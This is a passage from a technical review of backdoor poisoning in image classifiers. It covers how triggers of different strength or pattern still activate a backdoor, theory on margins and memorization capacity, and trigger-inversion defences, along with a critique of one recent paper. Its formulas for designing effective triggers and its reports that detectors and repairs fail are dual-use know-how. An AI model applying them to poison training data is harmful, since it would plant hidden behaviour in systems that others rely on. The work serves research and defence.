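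The trigger in *Checkerboard* is a very fine chessboard that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. The attacker needs some images of the target class to put it on, but no model and no other data. Yang and colleagues looked for the pattern that would stand out most from the natural variation between photographs. Since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, they gave each pixel i a value g_i between −1 and 1 and, in essence, maximised the differences between neighbours:

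maximise over g: Σ (g_i − g_j)², over all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels

A pair contributes at most 4, when one value is 1 and the other is −1. Every pair in the chessboard contributes 4, so no pattern can have a higher total. The chessboard also beat the alternatives in training. Under the same conditions, random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time, a chessboard with squares two pixels wide 33.9%, and vertical stripes 84.0%.

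Yang and colleagues strengthen their trigger at test time in some experiments, but their main results don't depend on it. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a 95.7% success rate with the same trigger strength in training and in use. An unpoisoned network assigned at most 5.2% of images with the pattern to the target class, so the poisoned data caused nearly all of the effect.

The stronger test-time trigger matters most when the poison is scarce or faint. With a single poisoned image out of 50,000, the success rate was 74.4% at matched strength and 95.9% at 1.5 times that strength. With 20 images altered by only 4 steps, it was 37.5% at matched strength and 95.9% with a test-time trigger of 10 steps. Training and testing at 10 steps gave almost the same rate, 95.7%, so in this case weakening the training trigger by more than half did not lower the success rate.

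On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, weakening the trigger in training did make the attack less successful. With a test strength of 24, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time after training at 16 and 89.2% after training at 12. It also needed far more poison on these photographs. The 520 poisoned images made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class.

The oldest finding, that an attack works better when the trigger is stronger in use than in training, still holds for a recent attack with very little poison. It also holds for different types of network. For a small vision transformer, doubling the trigger's strength in use raised the success rate from 35.8% to 79.6%.

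PoisonSpot, a method designed to detect clean-label poison, did poorly against this attack, flagging 5% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 74% of the clean ones. A defender who suspected a chessboard pattern could probably do much better by measuring how much of it each image contains, since ordinary photographs contain very little. Yang and colleagues used this measurement to clean inputs at test time but did not report using it to search the training data.

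## Mathematical conditions for a different trigger to work

In simple models, we can work out exactly when a changed trigger will still activate a backdoor. The simplest is a linear classifier, which gives an image x the score w·x + c and chooses the target class if the score is above zero. The vector w holds one weight for each pixel, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. Real image classifiers are deep networks, so the linear case is only an illustration.

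### A linear classifier

Let v be the trigger pattern, and suppose a trigger of strength b adds bv to the image. The score then changes by b(w·v) for any image.

Suppose clean images from other classes score −3, and training raises the poisoned ones to +1. The training trigger then has to add 4 points. At a training strength of 0.4, w·v must be 10, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. At a training strength of 1.0, a w·v of 4 is enough.

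| Training strength | w·v | Score with a test trigger of 0.4 | Score with a test trigger of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | +1 | +7 |
| 1.0 | 4 | −1.4 | +1 |

The model trained on the weak trigger responds to both test triggers, while the model trained on the strong trigger responds only to the strong one. Lin and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their grids of trigger strength.

The argument assumes that training makes w·v no larger than necessary. Ordinary training tends to do this, because the loss barely falls further once the model classifies the poisoned images confidently, and many training procedures also penalise large weights.

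A training trigger can also be too weak. At a strength of 0.05, w·v would have to be 80. Clean images contain a little of the pattern by chance, and if that amount typically varied by 0.1 from image to image, their scores would vary by 8 points. The model would then misclassify many clean images, so training can reach a lower total loss by not fitting the poisoned images.

### An exact formula for two classes

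*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* gives a precise version of this trade-off. The clean images of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes some images from the second class, adds a trigger of strength a, and labels them as the first. The learner then fits a linear classifier with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights. If the trigger pattern is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and the numbers of pixels and images are both large, the result is

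w·v = Aa / (B + Da²)

where A, B and D depend on the data, the penalty and the poisoning rate but not on a. For weak training triggers, w·v grows in proportion to a. For strong ones the a² term dominates, so w·v shrinks again. The peak is at a = √(B/D).

With a test trigger of strength b, the attack success rate is

Φ((b(w·v) − w·μ) / σ)

where σ is the spread of the scores and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The attack therefore succeeds on more than half of the images once b(w·v) is larger than w·μ.

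As an example, take a poisoning rate of 5% and set the other constants behind A, B and D to 1. The formulas then give these values:

| Training strength | w·v | Test strength needed for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 6.9 |

The model learns almost the same small weight on the trigger whether the trigger's strength in training is 1 or 20. A trigger of strength 1 is too weak for the model to learn properly, so it has little effect after training, and only much stronger triggers work. At strength 20, a small weight is enough because the trigger is so easy to learn.

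In this model, matching the training and test strengths has no special advantage. If σ stays fixed, the best training strength is about 4.4 for a test strength of 5 and about 4.5 for a test strength of 10. The best training strength depends mostly on the data and the poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues, working mainly with deep networks, placed the peak roughly where the strengths match, so the linear theory reproduces the rise and fall but not the position of the peak.

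The theory also predicts that clean accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because fitting the poisoned images then distorts the model's ordinary rule less. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues saw slightly larger losses of clean accuracy with weak triggers. More poison does not always help the attacker, because raising the poisoning rate can make w·v smaller when the training trigger is very strong.

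For a given strength, the best trigger is the pattern that varies least among clean images. This would help explain why a faint square was easier to learn in the black corner of a handwritten digit than in a colour photograph. It also fits the success of Yang and colleagues' fine chessboard, since ordinary photographs contain very little of that pattern.

The exact formula holds for the squared loss. For a wider range of losses, including that of logistic regression, the paper proves only that w·v peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero. An earlier analysis, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), covered the squared loss with data that vary equally in every direction. In the newer paper's experiments, logistic regression was trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars, and on artificial bell-shaped data with the same averages and variation. The measured curves stayed close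 to the theory's predictions, so the assumption about the shape of the data seems to do little harm here.

### Where deep networks differ

A linear classifier that responds to a trigger also responds to any stronger version of that trigger. In a deep network, the trigger's effect can vary from image to image, and the score for the target class can rise and then fall as the trigger gets stronger. A linear model therefore can't explain the cases in which Lin and colleagues made a trigger stronger and the attack failed.

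For some deep networks, however, a strong enough trigger provably works. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, studied networks that use the ReLU function and have no biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k as well. Suppose the output f(z) for a poisoned training input z is positive, which means the target class. If the test-time trigger adds kz to an ordinary image x, then

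f(x + kz) = k f(z + x/k) ≥ k f(z) − L‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and L limits how fast the output can change near z. As k grows, x/k shrinks, so the image matters less and less compared with the trigger. If f(z) is 0.9, L is 2 and no image is longer than 1, every k above about 2.2 guarantees the target class, provided that L is valid far enough around z.

The guarantee requires that an attacker can amplify the trigger without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, and a pattern added to a real image soon reaches it. Standard networks also have biases or similar constants, which break the scaling rule. The theorem shows that depth alone doesn't make strong triggers fail, but it doesn't apply directly to the networks in the experiments.

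Two triggers can also differ in more than strength. A linear classifier responds to any pattern u for which b(w·u) is large enough, even if u looks nothing like v. For a deep network, the closest equivalent condition is that the two triggers move an image to nearby places in feature space.

### One training trigger and a family of others

Feng and colleagues built their *Lilith* attack around this question. The victim's training data contains a single trigger, which they call the anchor. At test time the attacker draws triggers from a family that excludes the anchor, so the model was not trained on any of them.

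The attacker uses a substitute model to choose an anchor trigger that gives different images similar features, well inside the region that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker then varies the anchor's settings within fixed limits and looks for variants whose features stay near the anchor's. The family therefore contains only variations on one trigger, not arbitrary new patterns.

To measure what is lost by changing the trigger, Feng and colleagues define the trigger generalization gap:

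gap = max(0, success rate of the anchor − average success rate of the family)

If the anchor trigger works 99.5% of the time and the family of variants averages 97.1%, the gap is 2.4 percentage points. A few variants can fail without lowering the average much, so the variation in success rate within the family is also reported.

### The margin condition

The anchor's centre is the average of the features of many test images that all carry the anchor. The target margin γ is the target class's score at this centre minus the highest score of any other class there.

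The reach ρ of another trigger in the family is the distance from its centre to the anchor's centre, plus the radius around its centre that contains the features of nearly all images with that trigger. By the triangle inequality, the features of nearly all these images lie within ρ of the anchor's centre.

Suppose each class score changes by at most L per unit of distance in feature space. Over a distance ρ, the target score can fall by at most Lρ, and the best competing score can rise by at most Lρ. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2Lρ, and the model must still choose the target class if

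2Lρ < γ

For example, suppose L is 1 and the scores at the anchor's centre are 7 for the target class and 3 for its closest competitor. Then γ is 4, and the attack is guaranteed to succeed at distances below 2 from the centre. At a distance of 1.5, the target score is at least 5.5 and the competing score is at most 4.5, so the attack succeeds. At a distance of 2.5, the scores could be 4.5 and 5.5, so the attack could fail.

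If the radius covers a share 1 − δ of the images, the attack works on at least that share. The condition depends on the distance between the triggers' features, which could be large for patterns that look alike and small for patterns that look different. Defenders use the same kind of bound in certified training to guarantee that small changes do not alter a prediction.

### How far a trigger can change

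Feng and colleagues also turn the condition into a limit on changes to the trigger's settings. The largest change allowed is η, and C is the greatest distance an image's features can move per unit of change. C is the product of three rates: how fast the pattern changes with its settings, how fast the image changes with the pattern, and how fast the features change with the image.

Changing the settings by η moves each image's features by at most Cη, so the centre also moves by at most Cη. If the anchor's radius is r, the radius around the new centre is at most r + 2Cη, because both the image and the centre may have moved. Adding the distance between the centres gives a reach of at most r + 3Cη. Every trigger in the family is therefore guaranteed to work if

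r + 3Cη < γ / (2L)

With r = 0.5, C = 10, γ = 4 and L = 1, the right-hand side is 2:

0.5 + 30η < 2, so η < 0.05

This limit is stricter than necessary because its derivation goes through the new centre. An image with the anchor lies within r of the anchor's centre, and changing the trigger moves it by at most Cη, so it stays within r + Cη of the anchor's centre. In the example, the condition r + Cη < γ/(2L) gives η < 0.15, which allows changes three times as large under the same assumptions.

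The attacker can't measure these quantities on the victim's model. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that the ratio 2Lρ/γ, which must be below 1, is at most κ higher on the victim's model than on the substitute. They show that variants with a ratio below 1 − κ on the substitute will then work on the victim. If κ is 0.3, a variant with a ratio of 0.6 on the substitute will work, because its ratio on the victim can't exceed 0.9. If κ is 0.5, the victim's ratio could be 1.1, so there is no guarantee. The theorem assumes that two separately trained networks agree this closely, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

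### The tests of *Lilith*

The main tests cover 75 settings, which are every combination of five datasets, five networks and three poisoning rates (0.5%, 1% and 5%). The datasets include CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. Three of the networks are convolutional and two are vision transformers. The attacker's substitute model has a different architecture from the victim's model.

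At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the family's average success rate was at least 90% in all 25 pairs of dataset and network. At 1%, it ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%. The largest trigger generalization gap across the 75 settings was 5.4 percentage points, for ResNet-18 on the house numbers at the lowest poisoning rate.

The attack lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.4 points at the lowest poisoning rate and up to 5.3 at the highest. Owners who know how accurate their model should be might notice the larger drops.

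In a separate comparison that helps explain why the attack works, Feng and colleagues trained with one anchor, which succeeded 99.5% of the time, and generated test-time triggers in several ways. The subspace in the table is the limited set of directions in which they allowed the trigger's settings to vary.

| How they generated the test-time triggers | Average success rate (%) | Spread between variants (points) |
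|---|---|---|
| Learned, to keep features aligned with the anchor's | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Random, in the subspace, then filtered by features | 93.5 | 2.4 |
| Evenly spaced in the subspace | 91.4 | 1.6 |
| Random, in the subspace, unfiltered | 75.0 | 9.9 |
| Outside the subspace | 10.1 | 0.1 |

Filtering random triggers by their features raised the success rate by 18.5 points, which is good evidence that features matter. Feng and colleagues conclude that whether a trigger works depends mainly on alignment, not on how candidates are generated. But the evenly spaced triggers did almost as well as the filtered ones, even though the paper's table lists only bounded sampling for them, with no filtering by features. If they were unfiltered, the method of generating candidates also made a large difference.

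The 10.1% is also odd, because it looks like the score of a failed attack when the count includes images from the target class, which Feng and colleagues' definition leaves out. If they did include those images here, triggers outside the subspace did practically nothing, and the 75.0% corresponds to about 72% of the images from other classes. Either way, the ranking is the same, and some different triggers had almost no effect on this backdoor, much like the wrong keys that Chen and colleagues tried on theirs.

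Feng and colleagues also gave older attacks new trigger families with the same limits on how much they could change. Most of these attacks lost more of their success than *Lilith* did, which is unsurprising because they were not designed for a change of trigger. Flipping, noise, compression, resizing, partial covering and brightness changes had little effect on *Lilith*'s trigger family.

Several detectors did little better than chance against the attack. Cleaning each input was generally less effective against the backdoor than changing the model's features or breaking the link between the trigger and its label. This roughly fits the theory, because removing one pattern from an input leaves the target region in feature space intact. However, the other two approaches often lowered clean accuracy more.

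### What the theorems and tests leave open

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They assume the worst case, in which the target score falls and a competing score rises as fast as L permits along the whole path. Real scores may change much more slowly in most directions, so a trigger that doesn't meet the conditions may still work.

Feng and colleagues use L only to interpret the geometry and did not estimate it for their networks. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether any of the 75 successful settings met the condition, so the high success rates are compatible with the theory but don't confirm its numbers. The theory also assumes that the model has already learned the anchor with a positive margin, so it doesn't predict how much poisoned data that requires.

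The most important limit is that the attacker chose trigger families with suitable features. The main tests are strong evidence that an attacker can deliberately find many unseen triggers that work. They are much weaker evidence about triggers that change by accident, such as when a camera alters them, because nobody selects those changes for suitable features. The unfiltered random triggers are closer to that case, and they worked less often and less consistently, even though they stayed within a subspace the attacker had chosen.

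Zeng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues give success rates for unpoisoned networks, but Feng and colleagues do not, so it is unclear how much of the family's success comes from the backdoor. Some of the triggers might work partly as adversarial examples, because they are fairly strong and the attacker designed them to move features towards the target class. Their largest pixel change averages about 27 steps out of 255, compared with a limit of 16 in the training data for *Narcissus*.

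### Spare capacity to memorise a trigger

The margin condition assumes that the model already has a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) use a quantity called memorization capacity to describe when a learning problem allows a backdoor. Memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model of a given type can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

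If images have three pixels and the third is always black in clean data, a linear classifier can use the first two for its ordinary task. Its weight on the third has no effect on clean images, so training can set that weight to fit poisoned images in which the third pixel is lit. More generally, if images have d pixels but clean data varies in only s independent directions, a linear classifier's memorization capacity is at least d − s.

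By contrast, Manoj and Blum give a case in which a linear classifier has no spare capacity. Clean data fills every part of the input space, so the classifier can't change its answer anywhere without getting some clean inputs wrong. They prove that an attack meeting their definition of success is possible when the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least one, and impossible when it is zero. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoned fraction of a large dataset can be tiny.

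The definition of success uses a single trigger function. The attacker applies it to the poisoned training examples, and in the theorem, success is measured on new examples altered by the same function. In the notation used earlier, T_train = T_test. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors with k different triggers, but each trigger is the same in training and in use.

Manoj and Blum consider triggers that differ from the training trigger only when they analyse the defender's side. They count a classifier as robust on an input only if it gives the right answer under every trigger in an allowed class, whether or not that trigger appeared in the training data. They show that, given enough data, a learner who knows this class and can minimise the worst-case loss over its triggers can either learn a robust classifier or reject the training set as corrupted.

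Whether a different trigger works depends on how much the model can memorise and on which of the many rules that fit the training data the training procedure produces. If the example had a fourth pixel, also black in all clean images, and the poisoned images lit only the third, every weight on the fourth pixel would fit the training data equally well. With a large positive weight, lighting the fourth pixel would activate the target class, and with a weight of zero it would do nothing. A penalty on large weights would make the weight zero.

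### Generalization bounds for one trigger and for two

A generalization bound limits how badly a model can do on new examples, given how well it fits its training data. For a trigger mismatch, the useful bound would limit how often one trigger fails on a model trained on data poisoned with another.

The main bounds for backdoors assume the same trigger in training and in use. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, added a constant pattern to the poisoned inputs and measured the model's errors on new inputs with the same pattern. They found that the attack's effect depends on the poisoning rate, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data becomes rare most quickly. If clean data does not vary at all in some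 direction, even an extremely small trigger in that direction can succeed as the training set grows. This agrees with the preference for low-variance patterns in the linear theory.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, let the trigger vary with the image but state that the same rule generates it in training and in use. They study clean-label poisoning, where a model can fit the training data without responding to the trigger on other classes. Their bound therefore also requires the trigger to work as an adversarial example against a cleanly trained network, look similar on different images, and be an easy shortcut for the model to learn.

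Two of the theories described above let the trigger's strength differ between training and use but keep its pattern the same. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* varies the training strength while holding the test strength fixed, and Peinemann and colleagues let the attacker choose the two strengths separately. Feng and colleagues allow different patterns, but their theorem compares the features of a model that is already trained, so it doesn't give a bound that starts from the training data.

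The margin argument suggests a way to connect the two approaches. Suppose that, with the training trigger, 95% of test images from other classes end up in the target class with a margin above 3. If a new trigger moves each image's features by at most 1.2 from where the training trigger put them, and L is 1, each margin shrinks by at most 2.4 and stays positive, so the new trigger works on at least the same 95%. Such a bound would have to guarantee large margins on new images, not just correct predictions, and would need a usable estimate of L. It would not cover triggers that activate the target class from a distant part of feature space.

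## Other triggers found in trained models

Feng and colleagues showed with *Lilith* that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to respond to a family of triggers. A backdoor may also respond to patterns the attacker never considered, and anyone who finds one can use the backdoor too. Whether only the attacker can use it in practice depends on how many such patterns exist and how hard they are to find.

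*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if someone adds a specific trigger to the input. This early definition excludes other triggers, but the paper's experiments gave some of the first evidence that they can also produce the behaviour.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a finished model has a backdoor, using only the model and some correctly labelled images. Their method, trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern that sends most images to one class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Both go into the stamping formula of Li and colleagues, with m as the opacity:

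A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ Δ

For each class t in turn, the defender keeps the model's parameters fixed and solves

minimise over m and Δ: Σ L(f_θ(A(x_i, m, Δ)), t) + λ|m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term pushes the images towards class t, and the second keeps the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern sent more than 99% of the images to class t.

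The search can succeed for any class, even in a model without a backdoor, because a large enough patch covers whatever the picture shows. The size of the mask reveals a backdoor. If the attacker's trigger covers 16 pixels and works on every image, the smallest mask for the target class has a size of at most 16, while the other classes usually need much larger masks.

Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 12, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100, and the sizes differ from it by 88, 10, 0, 10 and 20. The median of these differences is 10. Wang and colleagues divide each difference by 1.4826 times this second median, which is 14.8 here, and flag a class with a small mask if the result is above 2. The first class scores 5.9, so they would flag it.

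All six backdoored models tested scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, one class in the first model and 23 in the second.

The recovered triggers were different patterns from the planted ones but worked slightly better, succeeding at least 97.5% of the time. The table lists each trigger's size and the average activation of the neurons most involved in the backdoor. The first four models have BadNets backdoors. In the last two, the attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons.

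| Model | Size, planted | Size, recovered | Activation, clean images | Activation, recovered trigger | Activation, planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.9 | 270 | 304 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 |
| Public figures | 576 | 171 | 5.38 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.1 |
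| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 14.0 |

In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger lay in the same corner as the white square the attacker had used, but some of its pixels were missing or had a different colour. In the last two models, it lay somewhere else in the image and looked nothing like the original. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its training trigger, and that the search removes every pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

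They take the activations as evidence that both triggers use the same backdoor. This is plausible, but any pattern that makes a model predict the target class would probably activate some of the neurons that support that class. The size comparison is better evidence because it includes clean models.

An outsider who finds a pattern that works as a trigger has not necessarily found a backdoor, even if the pattern is small. *Universal Soldier* (2023) explains that for a class without a backdoor, the search tends to find features typical of the class itself, and that on traffic signs or larger datasets these can be about as small as a real trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have working triggers of the same forms that attackers plant. In one example, such triggers made a model classify every cat as a bird.

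### One planted trigger and many that work

Trigger inversion returns one pattern per search. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the search from different random starting points. They found that the results formed a continuous set and that many triggers in it worked better than the planted one.

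To map this set, they trained a small network G that turns random numbers z into 3×3 triggers. Let F(u) be the average probability that the backdoored model gives to the target class when trigger u is on the image. G learns to minimise

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α × (the estimated variety of G's triggers)

The first part is zero for any trigger that scores above the threshold β, so beyond that point G benefits only from producing more varied triggers, not stronger ones. This spreads its output over as much of the working set as it can reach.

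There are 512 ways to fill a 3×3 square with black and white pixels, or 51 if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions count as the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues planted each of the 51 patterns in a separate model, at a poisoning rate of 1%. With β at 0.8, the triggers that G produced for the true target class always had an average success rate above 94.3%, while the average for the other nine classes in the same model stayed below 5.8%. This difference is good evidence that the extra triggers come from the poisoning, because if CIFAR-10 classifiers were generally weak against 3×3 patches, the search should have done well for the other classes too.

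The sets of working triggers had different shapes. For a small chequerboard, the planted pattern, its inverse and some patterns in between all worked. This may be because Qiao and colleagues placed the trigger at a random position in each poisoned image. A chequerboard moved by one pixel matches its inverse in six of the nine squares, so a model that must recognise the pattern anywhere may have trouble telling the two apart.

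These backdoors were still far from responding to every pattern. Qiao and colleagues assumed they knew the trigger's size and searched only patches of that size. A backdoor can fail to respond to nearly every pattern that people happen to try, such as the wrong keys tested by Chen and colleagues, and still respond to many that a search would find.

The set also matters for repairing a model. Qiao and colleagues retrained backdoored models on images that carried a recovered trigger and the correct label. The planted trigger sometimes still worked more than 51% of the time after retraining with a single recovered trigger, but at most 5.9% of the time after retraining with triggers drawn from the whole set, with β at 0.9.

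### Patches that an outsider can build

Sun and colleagues asked whether a person could take over a poisoned classifier without the original trigger or any training data. They observed that an image with a trigger on it is a kind of adversarial example, which is an input with a small computed change that makes a model err. For ordinary networks, though, these changes mostly look like noise, so a poisoned model's adversarial examples may not reveal the trigger.

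To get changes that a person can interpret, they used an existing technique called Denoised Smoothing. It adds random noise to the image, cleans the result with a separate denoising network D, and passes it to the poisoned classifier f. After many repetitions, it takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the most frequent value of f(D(x + noise))

An image must change a lot before the combined classifier g misclassifies it, and the changes tend to resemble features the classifier relies on. In poisoned classifiers, the changes often contained dense patches in the colours of the planted trigger. A person then picked one of these patches and either cropped it or made a plain patch in the colour of one representative pixel. Sun and colleagues pasted the resulting 30×30 patch onto other test images.

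They tried this on classifiers for two or five classes of ImageNet photographs, poisoned with three attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are for triggers from the method of Qiao and colleagues and for random crops from the same adversarial examples.

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Hand-picked patch | Qiao and colleagues' method | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
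| BadNets | 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 65.3 | 20.4 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 11.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 54.9 | 14.9 |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 35.9 | 8.2 |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 40.1 | 18.0 |

The hand-picked patch beat the planted trigger every time, but the margin is probably a little overstated. For the five-class BadNets model, 89.2% is the best score from several patches, while only one planted trigger was tested. The tests were also small, with 50 images for the two-class models and 200 for the others. Images from the target class don't seem to have inflated the rates, because a random crop would almost certainly have scored higher than 8.2% in a two-class test that included them.

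Other triggers were harder to find when the planted trigger had no distinctive colours. Sun and colleagues planted a black and white trigger in a model that had to recognise pandas, which are also black and white. The adversarial examples showed no clear patches of colour, though black areas tended to have straight edges. By making much larger changes to the images, they still cropped two noisy patches that worked as triggers 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger.

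They also attacked models that other people had poisoned, without having seen the original triggers. TrojAI is a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers for testing defences, released in rounds of increasing difficulty. On 20 poisoned classifiers from each of the first four rounds, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% in the first round to 82.2% in the fourth. They left out models whose trigger is a photo filter, because a patch can't imitate a filter. The method also doesn't directly apply to warped or blended triggers.

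### Whether the patches depend on the poisoning

Researchers had already made patches that fool clean classifiers, so the patches Sun and colleagues made might have had nothing to do with poisoning. To check, Sun and colleagues applied their procedure to clean ImageNet classifiers. They saw no obvious colour patterns until they tripled the size of the changes, and the patches they then built caused few errors. The result was less decisive for two clean TrojAI classifiers, which classified more than half of the patched images correctly, so their error rate could still have been quite high.

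A user study gave a cleaner comparison and tested whether the method requires expertise. Fifteen people with a computer science background but no knowledge of backdoor attacks examined 50 TrojAI classifiers and decided which were poisoned. The five who used the smoothed adversarial examples were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who used ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for the five who used saliency maps.

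The patches built by the first group worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. Random crops worked 8% and 3% of the time, respectively. Each group had only five people, and these models came from the easiest round. Still, the same people used the same tool on both kinds of model, so the 91-point gap is hard to explain without the poisoning.

Sun and colleagues conclude that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor". Their evidence is strong for patch triggers in the models they tested, but it applies to outsiders who have the model's parameters, which their procedure needs to compute how the output changes with each pixel. They also mention people who use classifiers through online services, but someone who can only submit images and read the answers would have to estimate those changes another way.

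### A shared direction in feature space

If quite different patterns activate the same backdoor, they should have something in common inside the network. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a direction in feature space along which a planted trigger moves an image. The paper reports that once the features have moved far enough in that direction, the model predicts the target class whatever else the image contains. Wang, Mei and colleagues added this as a constraint on trigger inversion, and they warn that an unconstrained search can return changes unrelated to the backdoor.

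*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, builds its whole account on such a direction. The researchers take correctly classified images, add the planted trigger to a copy of each, and compare the average features φ of the two sets:

d = (average of φ with the trigger − average of φ without it) / (the length of that difference)

They then change each image x a little at a time in order to

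maximise over x′: −L(f(x′), t) + β φ(x′)·d, with no pixel of x′ differing from x by more than ε

The first term rewards a confident prediction of the target class, and the second rewards moving the features along d. The researchers call the result an alternative trigger. It differs from the patches of Sun and colleagues in two ways. The search computes a new change for every image, so nobody can print it on a sticker and reuse it. Computing d also requires the planted trigger, which an outsider doesn't have.

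On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a BadNets backdoor, the search succeeded on 99.78% of images. Across three datasets, two networks and four attacks, its success rate ranged from 63.44% to 100%.

To check the direction d, the researchers directly moved the features of 100 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This confirms that d leads into the target class, but moving features in a clean model from the average of the other classes towards the average of the target class should have much the same effect.

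### Repaired models

The paper's most striking results are for models that a defender has tried to repair. One repair method, BAN, retrains the model while disturbing its neurons in the ways that do the most harm. Another, NAD, retrains it to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean model. The table shows success rates in per cent on repaired CIFAR-10 models.

| Planted backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | New perturbations after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | New perturbations after NAD |
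|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

After the model was repaired with BAN, the planted BadNets trigger worked about as often as chance, but newly computed perturbations still made the model assign 80.88% of images to the target class. The researchers infer that the repair stopped the planted trigger from working without removing the backdoor.

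They also tried unlearning, which means retraining on images that carry a trigger and the correct label. Unlearning the planted trigger generally disabled it, except with input-aware backdoors, but new perturbations still worked. Unlearning the perturbations was even less effective. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the perturbations used for retraining still succeeded 97.70% of the time.

### Doubts about the inference

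All of this would also happen if the perturbations were ordinary adversarial examples. Small computed changes easily fool networks trained in the usual way, and an attacker can generally choose changes that make the network predict any given class.

The paper contains evidence for this simpler explanation. The researchers ran a plain targeted attack, which drops the term for d and only tries to reach the target class. With changes of at most 8 steps out of 255, it succeeded on 98.18% of images for the unrepaired BadNets model on CIFAR-10. At 32 steps, the budget given in the text for the search guided along d, the plain attack did at least as well as the guided one in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor on ResNet-18.

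The plain attack's success rate doesn't rise with the strength of the backdoor either. On CIFAR-10, the planted WaNet trigger worked only 60.29% of the time, yet the plain attack at 8 steps succeeded 99.07% of the time on that model. The input-aware trigger worked 88.32% of the time, but the plain attack succeeded only 22.34% of the time on that model. If the perturbations succeeded by using the backdoor, we would generally expect the plain attack to do better on models where the planted trigger works more often.

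The researchers acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show that a perturbation uses the backdoor, and they rely on d to tell whether it does. But the guided search rewards movement along d, so such movement in its results is expected. They report that the guided search produces more of this movement than the plain attack in every setting, yet they describe the movement as similar for both and conclude that both reach the same region.

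The backdoor region is too large to settle the matter. The paper first describes it as part of the target class but later defines it as every feature vector that the model assigns to that class. Under the second definition, it includes the feature vectors of any successful adversarial example and of an ordinary photograph of the target class.

The abstract also announces a proof that alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. What the paper offers is an argument from assumptions. It assumes that most small changes to a triggered image leave the prediction unchanged, which directly gives slight variations on the planted trigger. For very different patterns, it reasons about the last layer. Let w be that layer's weights for the target class, and split them into a part along d and a remainder r at right angles to it:

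w = v d + r

If an input change moves the features by h, the target score rises by

w·h = v (d·h) + r·h

The researchers observe that v is large and expect r·h to be small because feature space has many dimensions. Any change that moves the features along d should then favour the target class. Since many images give similar features, they expect many different changes to have this effect.

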